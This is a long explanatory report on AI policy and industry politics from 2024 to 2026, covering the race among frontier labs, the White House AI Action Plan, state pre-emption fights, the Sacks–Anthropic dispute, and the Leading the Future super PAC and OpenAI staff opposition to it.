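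Musk said in 2024 that AI had a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity, but that the good outcomes probably outweighed the bad. When xAI launched a new model in July 2025, he said he had more or less accepted that AI might turn out badly, and would at least like to be alive to see it. His curiosity is understandable, but it isn't a reason for everyone else to accept the risk.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

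Anthropic's leaders say that AI might cause a catastrophe, but that they are building it because somebody else will if they don't. The company calls this strategy "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values it wants Claude to have. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less.

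The main objection to a careful lab joining the race is that another competitor makes the race faster and more dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that three careless labs are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab, with only a 10% chance, joins them. If all four are equally likely to win, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes every lab cut its testing, and this adds three percentage points to each lab's risk, the overall risk is 20.5%. That is higher than before the careful lab joined, even though it is still the safest of the four.

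Anthropic's defenders can reply that market forces already drive the race, so one more company adds little speed. They can also argue that a careful lab does good even if it never finishes first, because its researchers can study the most capable models, its views on regulation are harder to dismiss as ignorant, and competitors may copy its practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework three months later. The timing is consistent with copying, but governments were pressing all the labs for such rules that autumn, so OpenAI might have adopted its framework anyway.

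Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and Musk founded xAI after he too had lost faith in OpenAI. Each new company was supposed to be a better place to build AI than the existing ones, but each also added another competitor. Because every founder can claim that their company will be better, the claim is poor evidence that any particular founder is careful.

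The argument that a careful lab should work at the frontier doesn't by itself justify releasing the most capable model first. A lab can stay close to the frontier by matching its competitors' models soon after they appear, and this may be enough to attract safety researchers and be heard in Washington. To justify releasing first, the lab would need a further argument, such as that it can't raise enough money otherwise. That may be true, but then commercial pressure is already affecting the decisions that the company's carefulness was meant to protect.

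A leader whose sincere reason for not slowing down is that others won't should welcome rules that slow everyone down equally. Amodei was consistent with this in September 2026, when he called on the whole industry to control its pace. A leader who gives the same reason for building quickly but opposes any common limit needs to explain why.

### Measuring faith in technology

Pérez-Urbina tried to compare such texts more systematically. He identified 19 powerful people in AI, including all six leaders in the table, and found 32 eligible texts. The study covered only op-eds, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, so Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified. He then chose the seven people who had written the most on the subject and on the most separate dates, and took two texts from each. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Khosla, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa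 Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investor Hemant Taneja.

He labelled individual sentences. Some labels marked faith in technology, such as the belief that it is the main engine of progress, while others marked how the writer responded to a worry about AI. He gave each label a weight of one or two, adjusted for the length of the text, and calculated two scores:

adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it

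balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ their sum

A text with 10 points for and 5 against would therefore score 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance, where 0.5 means perfectly balanced.

"The Intelligence Age" and both of Andreessen's texts scored as strongly in favour of the doctrine. Amodei's remarks at the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit scored as strongly against it, while his *Machines of Loving Grace* scored as tempered optimism. In 10 of the 14 texts, the writer both predicted a near-utopian future and described technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen used the tactic of acknowledging a risk and then moving past it. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risks. For five of the seven writers, the later text scored higher than the earlier one.

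The scores are a poor guide to how fast these people want AI to advance. Pérez-Urbina gives two points in favour of techno-supremacy to any sentence that proposes a technical solution to a worry about AI. A researcher who wanted to halt AI until engineers had learned to control it would therefore earn points for describing how they might do so. A sentence that refutes a worry also counts in favour of techno-supremacy, however good the refutation is.

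With only two texts per author, a change in score may also reflect a change of subject. Amodei was explaining a safety policy in 2023 and describing AI's benefits in 2024, so his scores would probably have differed even if his beliefs had not changed. Pérez-Urbina recognises this problem and warns that writers adapt to their audience.

He is less cautious about the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He takes the failure of 18 of the 19 to sign it as evidence that they had diverged from the concern with safety. But Amodei and Hassabis were among the 18, and two months later both signed the statement on extinction. Someone can take the danger seriously and still think a particular pause is a bad idea.

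### Who changed position

Pichai's change is one of the clearest in the study. In 2020 he argued in the Financial Times that governments needed to regulate AI, and listed safety and fairness among the aims of good rules. In February 2025 he wrote that policy should address risks without "stymying innovation". In between, ChatGPT had become the first serious challenger to Google's search engine in years, and Donald Trump had returned to office promising to remove obstacles to American AI. Either could explain the new emphasis. So could the occasion, because he wrote the second piece for a Paris summit where governments wanted to talk about opportunity.

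Altman's score rose sharply within two months. In July 2024 he wrote in The Washington Post about whether democracies or autocracies would control AI, and in September he published "The Intelligence Age". OpenAI had released its o1 reasoning model earlier that month, and it completed a large funding round in early October. Heise online notes that he gave no specific reason for the timing. The new model may have made him more confident, and the essay was also useful reading for investors.

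In July 2024 Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. By then Llama 4, Meta's latest open model, had disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg was paying enormous sums to recruit a new superintelligence team. He cited safety, and publishing more capable models is riskier, but Meta's spending on researchers also gave it a commercial reason to stop giving their work away.

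Musk's actions changed more than his statements about the danger of AI. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause, and four months later he announced xAI. In June 2025 he told an audience at Y Combinator that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Anthropic also argues that AI is coming anyway, but it adds that it would be more careful, a claim that is not part of Musk's reason.

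Amodei changed his mind in 2026 about whether a slowdown could work. In January he still thought that no agreement to slow down would hold, but by September he was asking his competitors to make one. He had already warned about catastrophe even in his most optimistic essay, where he called the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a good future.

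## Accelerationist policy in Washington and the attack on Anthropic, 2025–2026

Donald Trump's second administration gave technology investors a direct part in making AI policy. In December 2024 Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*. Vice-President JD Vance had also worked in venture capital, and Peter Thiel had financed his Senate campaign. Sacks and Vance both argued that overregulating AI was a greater danger to America than underregulating it, though neither drew on e/acc's arguments from physics.

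### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also refused to sign the summit's closing statement (Deseret News, 2025). The speech changed no law, but it showed other governments that Washington would not join them in writing strict rules.

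Vance relied on two accelerationist claims. The first was that delay does great harm, because restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He did not estimate the harm. The second was that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had said the same about SB 1047 the year before.

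Vance disagreed with the lab leaders about what AI is. He compared it to the steam engine and promised that it would "never replace human beings", while Altman and Amodei expect systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Fear of extinction would be a silly reason to slow down a better steam engine, but if Altman and Amodei are right, Vance's case for speed leaves out the main risk. He said near the end that safety concerns don't all "go out the window", but not which ones he would keep.

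### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. Trump presented it at an event hosted by the Hill & Valley Forum and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser.

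The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted Vance's line about paralysis and described the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to review the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against companies, and to consider a state's AI laws when allocating funding. It also called for faster permits for data centres. Most of these measures rested on the accelerationist claim that private companies will produce the benefits of AI if officials do not hinder them.

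The rest of the plan fits that description less well. It includes government research into how AI models work, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and tighter enforcement of limits on selling chips abroad. Anthropic said it was "encouraged" by the plan, but asked for attention to catastrophic risks and strong export controls. The next day, in July 2025, the White House counted Anthropic as a supporter by printing this statement in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of endorsements.

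### Attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. It isn't accelerationist in itself, since Congress could replace fifty weak state laws with one strict national law. The accelerationist version removes the state rules before Congress has agreed on anything to put in their place. Washington has tried several versions:

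| Date | Attempt | What had come of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling on whether the administration could override state law this way |
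| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft overriding state laws for three years | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring states from putting new duties on AI developers in three areas | One of its two sponsors was rewriting it to spare stricter state laws |

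Supporters of pre-emption argue that differing state laws slow AI down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the estimate therefore assumes that pre-emption would speed up adoption, which is what it is supposed to show.

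Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president can't abolish state laws by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) records that he has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. The administration still had some effect without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over the original, though legislators may also have had reasons unrelated to the lawsuits.

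Sacks left his White House job during this. He had been a special government employee, which let him keep working in the private sector but limited him to 130 days of service, not necessarily consecutive. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) notes that people had wondered how he was still in the post after more than a year. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official confirmed in March 2026 that his term was over. He became co-chairman of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg.

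Two months before he left, Sacks warned that America could lose the AI race because of too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026). The push for pre-emption continued after he left, which suggests that it no longer depended on one adviser.

The November midterms changed the prospects more than his departure did, because they gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her revision would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Companies would get much less of what they wanted, because they would still have to check the rules in every state.

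### Jack Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He described himself as optimistic about AI but "deeply afraid" of where it was heading. He wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that people can only learn to live with it if they admit this. He did not ask for a pause, but according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

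Sacks answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. He said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also said he agreed with Vance about maximising AI's helpful uses and minimising its harmful ones. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies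 behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Sacks and Clark agreed about more than their quarrel suggests. Clark wrote that AI systems contain something "we can neither fully explain or predict". The Action Plan Sacks signed in July makes nearly the same point, that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". The plan and Clark both treated this as a reason to fund research. Clark also found it frightening, and a reader can think his fear is exaggerated while accepting that the problem is real.

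### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when rules that are supposed to protect the public end up serving the industry they regulate. One way a company can bring this about is to ask for rules that its competitors can't afford to follow. Suppose complying with a law costs $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $4 million would lose half its revenue. The large company might welcome such a law even if it did nothing for safety.

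The state law that Anthropic most recently supported would be poorly suited to this purpose. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed two weeks before Sacks's post, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a start-up that builds an app on another company's model has no duties under it. SB 1047 had also spared small developers.

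Colorado's 2024 law is a better example of a rule that could hurt small companies. It covered businesses that merely used AI for important decisions, such as whom to hire, and gave only partial exemptions to those with fewer than 50 employees. Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic was behind it. The same trade group that favours pre-emption counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. It is hard to believe that one company was "principally responsible" for all those bills, and legislators had many other reasons to write them.

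The pattern of support also doesn't look much like regulatory capture. If frontier safety rules protected large companies from small ones, Google and Meta should have been the strongest supporters of SB 1047, but both opposed it. Vance had advised politicians to ask whether a rule helps the public or the incumbent, and the same question applies to removing rules. When the Action Plan came out, Joel Kaplan of Meta praised it for creating the right regulatory environment for "companies like ours".

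A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic had already published a safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring one would cost it little and might force less careful competitors to spend money. Anthropic also markets itself as the safe choice, which is more valuable when the public fears AI. States could later lower the revenue threshold or add more expensive duties. These are reasons to read Anthropic's proposals closely, but the competitors who would pay under the existing thresholds are companies like OpenAI and xAI, not struggling start-ups that need protection.

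Sacks also accused Anthropic of spreading fear as a strategy, which implies that its leaders don't mean what they say. They had these fears before they founded the company, and left OpenAI partly because of them. They could be sincere and also profit from being believed, just as Sacks could sincerely want fewer rules while working as a technology investor. In August 2026, after leaving the White House, he was still accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune pointed out in response that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

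### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Musk, whose xAI was competing for military business, wrote that Anthropic hated Western civilisation.

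The disagreement was over who decides how the military uses a model, although Hegseth's mention of effective altruism made it sound like the old quarrel with the accelerationists. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have slowed AI development. A person could want AI developed as fast as possible and still not want the government to use it to spy on citizens. Altman said he shared both limits, yet OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

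In a message to staff that leaked in March, Amodei attributed the administration's treatment of Anthropic to the company's support for regulation and its failure to donate to Trump or flatter him. He apologised for the message's tone. He was not a neutral judge, but Fortune reached a similar view in June, attributing Anthropic's clashes with the government to its refusal to play by "the new rules of Trump's Washington". Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the Action Plan, condemned Hegseth's move as an attempt to destroy the company. Ball's objection is good evidence that someone could support the administration's policy of faster AI without supporting its treatment of Anthropic.

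### Acceleration, nationalism and party loyalty

Wanting faster AI, wanting America to beat China and wanting to please Trump would each have led someone to support most of the Action Plan, so other decisions are better evidence of a person's motives.

The clearest case is the sale of chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson raised with Clark in an interview. On this question Anthropic, which officials called woke, was more hawkish than the White House. Supporters of the sales, including Sacks, replied that China would otherwise build its own chips and stop depending on American ones. That argument is also nationalist, but it favours selling more chips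 and having more AI in the world.

Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November the Republican House speaker and the House Democratic leader both supported new restrictions. The administration would probably have been slower to approve the sales if beating China had been its overriding aim.

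The executive order against "woke" AI, which Trump signed the day the Action Plan came out, also fits accelerationism badly. It stops the government from buying models that officials consider ideologically biased. That gives developers another condition to satisfy, and some accelerationists would surely have complained if a Democratic president had imposed it.

Party loyalty explains less about the White House's opposition to an AI bill in Utah, because the bill's sponsor was a Republican. State representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The heaviest requirements applied to companies earning at least $500 million a year, so the bill was unlikely to crush start-ups. The White House still told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable",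 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, though it doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans wanted AI regulation, since many things affect a primary. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia said at a debate in Washington on 1 December that he would bring the bill back in the next session. He also opposed freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

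## The Leading the Future super PAC and the OpenAI staff who opposed it

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of its main backers. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that it would back AI-friendly politicians in both parties and follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. Within a year, some OpenAI employees were donating to a rival super PAC.

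Zac Moffat and longtime Democratic operative Josh Vlasto run the Leading the Future network. It includes separate super PACs for the two parties and a non-profit called Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

Leading the Future says it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Hardly anyone favours undue delay, so this says little about which rules it would accept. Its choice of opponents is more informative. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

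### Who paid for it

In June 2026 Transformer reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) attributes $50 million to their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. These are almost certainly the same money, not separate donations totaling $100 million. Reuters, citing federal election records, gives $50 million as the combined total for the two men and the firm. If the firm paid part of that itself, Transformer must have counted its share as the two men's.

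Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to the records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes the super PAC, said in June that this was about a third of the $75 million raised by then. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave roughly the other two-thirds, so other donors had apparently contributed very little.

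The group also announced that it had $140 million "committed", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The Brockmans had pledged $50 million, half of it for 2026, but never gave the second half. If Leading the Future counted their whole pledge, the $140 million included at least $25 million that it never received.

### Brockman's reasons

Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which he described as developing highly capable AI and spreading its benefits to everyone. *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* recounts the interview in Obsolete, the newsletter of Garrison Lovely, a journalist who often criticises the company. Brockman has also said that he gave in a personal capacity. Both statements can be true, since people may spend their own money on their employer's cause. But Brockman can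 hardly expect others to treat the donations as unconnected with OpenAI when he says they serve its mission.

He has denied that he opposes regulation as such. "Being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation," he wrote on X in 2025. "It means being thoughtful." In May 2026 he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. These remarks put him closer to ordinary techno-optimism than to e/acc, but he funded a group that campaigned against candidates who wanted more regulation.

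He also had a financial interest in light rules, because OpenAI would lose money if a federal requirement delayed its models. He may have wanted good relations with the White House too. In 2025 he and his wife gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Nobody else in OpenAI's leadership gave on this scale. Sam Altman's largest political contribution that year was $7,000, according to Gizmodo.

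### Staff complaints and the statement of 1 June

In the spring of 2026, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project found that Build American AI, part of the Leading the Future network, was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that it had not known about this and had dropped the contractor. A week later, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers, including her, deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat.

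OpenAI employees raised their concerns with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, at a meeting in May. One employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense and that staff pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. Staff were also unhappy about some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for the Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

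OpenAI answered on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans were acting for themselves, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It also criticised political groups that use astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages.

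Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could now show the post to people who worked in Congress.

Jain's point mattered because many people in Washington thought the super PAC spoke for OpenAI. Roon, the pseudonymous account whose posts traders had once searched for inside information, wrote that the group and OpenAI's policy staff had opposite views on some issues. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted. Roon may have been right about the policies, but members of Congress who fear attack adverts have good reason to pay more attention to the $25 million from OpenAI's president than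 to a blog post.

Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Lorenz and Johnston had connected the group to accounts called "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The John Doomer account posed as someone terrified of AI and made people who worry about AI look deranged and violent. It had posted a picture of an assault rifle and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away.

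### What OpenAI left out

Transformer found that the company's statement omitted Lehane's part in creating the super PAC. OpenAI acknowledged that people setting up the group had consulted him in 2025, but said he was not currently involved. Transformer also reported that AI policy specialists believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help run the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that does not confirm it.

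Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

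Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's. He said that Leading the Future funded his group, so a gift from Brockman to the super PAC could have reached it indirectly. His message would then be wrong about the donor, but it would still mean that someone running part of the network saw OpenAI as a paying client with influence. Public records can't settle this because Build American AI keeps its donors secret.

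OpenAI's denial that it paid for the group is probably true on the available evidence, but the company was less candid about how the group began. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Obsolete, reported that Brockman, Lehane and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs had taken part in early conversations about shaping policies friendly to the industry.

### The Bores primary and Guardrails Alliance

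Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes the race as a split between Brockman and some of his employees. The Mission Local article reports that Leading the Future spent $6 million against Bores through a committee called Think Big. Bloomberg later put the figure at $8 million. Public First, a political network that wants stricter AI rules, spent $15 million supporting him. Its funders include Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Reuters reports that Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, the network's political action committee.

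Bores lost, which Bloomberg called perhaps Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But Public First, which supported Bores, had spent about twice as much as the group that opposed him, so AI industry money can't fully explain his loss. Manhattan Democrats also had many other things to consider. The attacks may have changed some votes, but nobody can know how he would have done without them.

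The campaign against Bores could still have discouraged other politicians from sponsoring similar laws. A legislator in another state might see $8 million of hostile advertising and decide to write a bill about something else. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, but it had little to lose by doing so because the act had already become law.

Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC backed by tech workers and unions, launched that June with $5 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*. It spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported in July that seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. Two of them seem to have given nearly all of this, since Mission Local attributes $205,000 to two OpenAI workers. The seven employees' total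 was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

One of the donors, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, also gave $200,000 to a separate group supporting Bores. He had worked at OpenAI since 2022 on reducing the harm AI might do to society. He told WIRED he had become concerned that this research would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold private companies accountable. He named Brockman as one of the billionaires who had funded Leading the Future "to keep AI unregulated".

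### Why Brockman stopped giving

On 11 June, ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac revealed the message in The New York Times on 30 September.

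He told staff he was withdrawing almost two weeks before Bores lost, so the backlash after the race, which Bloomberg links to his withdrawal, cannot explain his decision. At that point, Guardrails Alliance had not launched publicly, and news of his employees' donations to it did not come out until July.

According to Lovely's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down, and Brockman's explanation supports this, because he mentioned the effect on people at OpenAI. But his second payment was already late when Lehane had his tense meeting with staff. Leading the Future had told The New York Times in February that it expected the money by the end of March, more than a month before the meeting. Brockman may have had doubts before the meeting, or he may have been slow to pay and then decided against it. Employees could also have complained to him earlier in private.

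Pressure also came from outside OpenAI. In Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the news by saying that progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "toxic" and that "the pressure is working." In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, also said he would not give again. Conway doesn't work at OpenAI, so complaints from its employees can't be the only reason donors were leaving.

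Staff had no formal say over how Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent his money, but they probably helped to stop his second $25 million. They could not recover the first $25 million or control how the group used it. Brockman made no public announcement, so for more than three months candidates could not know that the super PAC would have less money than it claimed. The group still had Andreessen Horowitz's money and kept spending through the autumn.

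It was also a fairly easy concession for OpenAI's leaders. Brockman kept $25 million, and the company got rid of an embarrassment as its own policy was moving away from the super PAC's. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. A demand that OpenAI delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of employees' power.

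The dispute is weak evidence of how fast the employees wanted AI to advance. An engineer who hoped for superintelligence next year could still be appalled by John Doomer's assault rifle, or resent having to explain to congressional staff that Leading the Future didn't speak for OpenAI. Someone could object to the $25 million for Trump without having an opinion about frontier models. Cerón Uribe wanted companies to be accountable, but a law requiring a lab to publish its safety plan wouldn't necessarily slow the lab much.

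The silence of other employees is just as hard to interpret. Pho and Waldron found no OpenAI worker who had matched Brockman's giving. But few of them could have afforded to, and a super PAC with $50 million from one venture capital firm and its founders had little need for small donations from employees who agreed with it.

### The November results

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). These are Bloomberg's figures, published by NDTV Profit when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, while Public First reported spending more than $63 million.

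The win rates mostly reflect which races each group entered. Suppose the groups' spending has no effect. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect about 43 wins out of 48. A group that backs 17 candidates in even contests should expect eight or nine. The second group would look much less successful, although neither had changed any result.

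Bloomberg didn't publish the odds for each race, so this example can't show how much influence either group had. But Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future had backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. Public First did some of this too. A New York Times analysis, quoted by Common Dreams, found that by late September the two groups had together spent $52.6 million on seats unlikely to change party. That equals roughly 45% of their total spending by the election.

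A seat can be safe for a party without being safe for a candidate. In Manhattan, the Democratic primary was the contest that mattered, and outside money can make more difference in a primary because voters can't choose by party. A fairer comparison would therefore include close primaries as well as close general elections. Bloomberg's report names only a few races that turned out to be competitive:

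| Race | Who spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores; Public First for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House primary | Public First for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Mississippi Senate | Leading the Future for Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican | Undecided when Bloomberg reported |

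Each group got the result it wanted in one of its two decided races. Two races each are far too few to show whose money worked better, and journalists tend to pick out races with surprising results. Graham's defeat was one of the year's biggest surprises. Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million backing her in a heavily Republican state, presumably expecting her to win easily.

A win-loss count of the candidates a group supports also leaves out its successful attacks. Leading the Future's 41 wins don't include Bores's defeat, although the group spent more opposing him than supporting Graham. Such a count would also miss most of Guardrails Alliance's campaign against candidates backed by AI money. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the campaign targeted both parties in competitive districts.

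Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." His group helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law. But public opinion may have helped such candidates more than the group's adverts did. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

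Leading the Future also could not rely on the winning candidates it had backed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". The group spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, was closer to its position. He had concerns about AI but wanted a federal law to protect American innovation and competitiveness.

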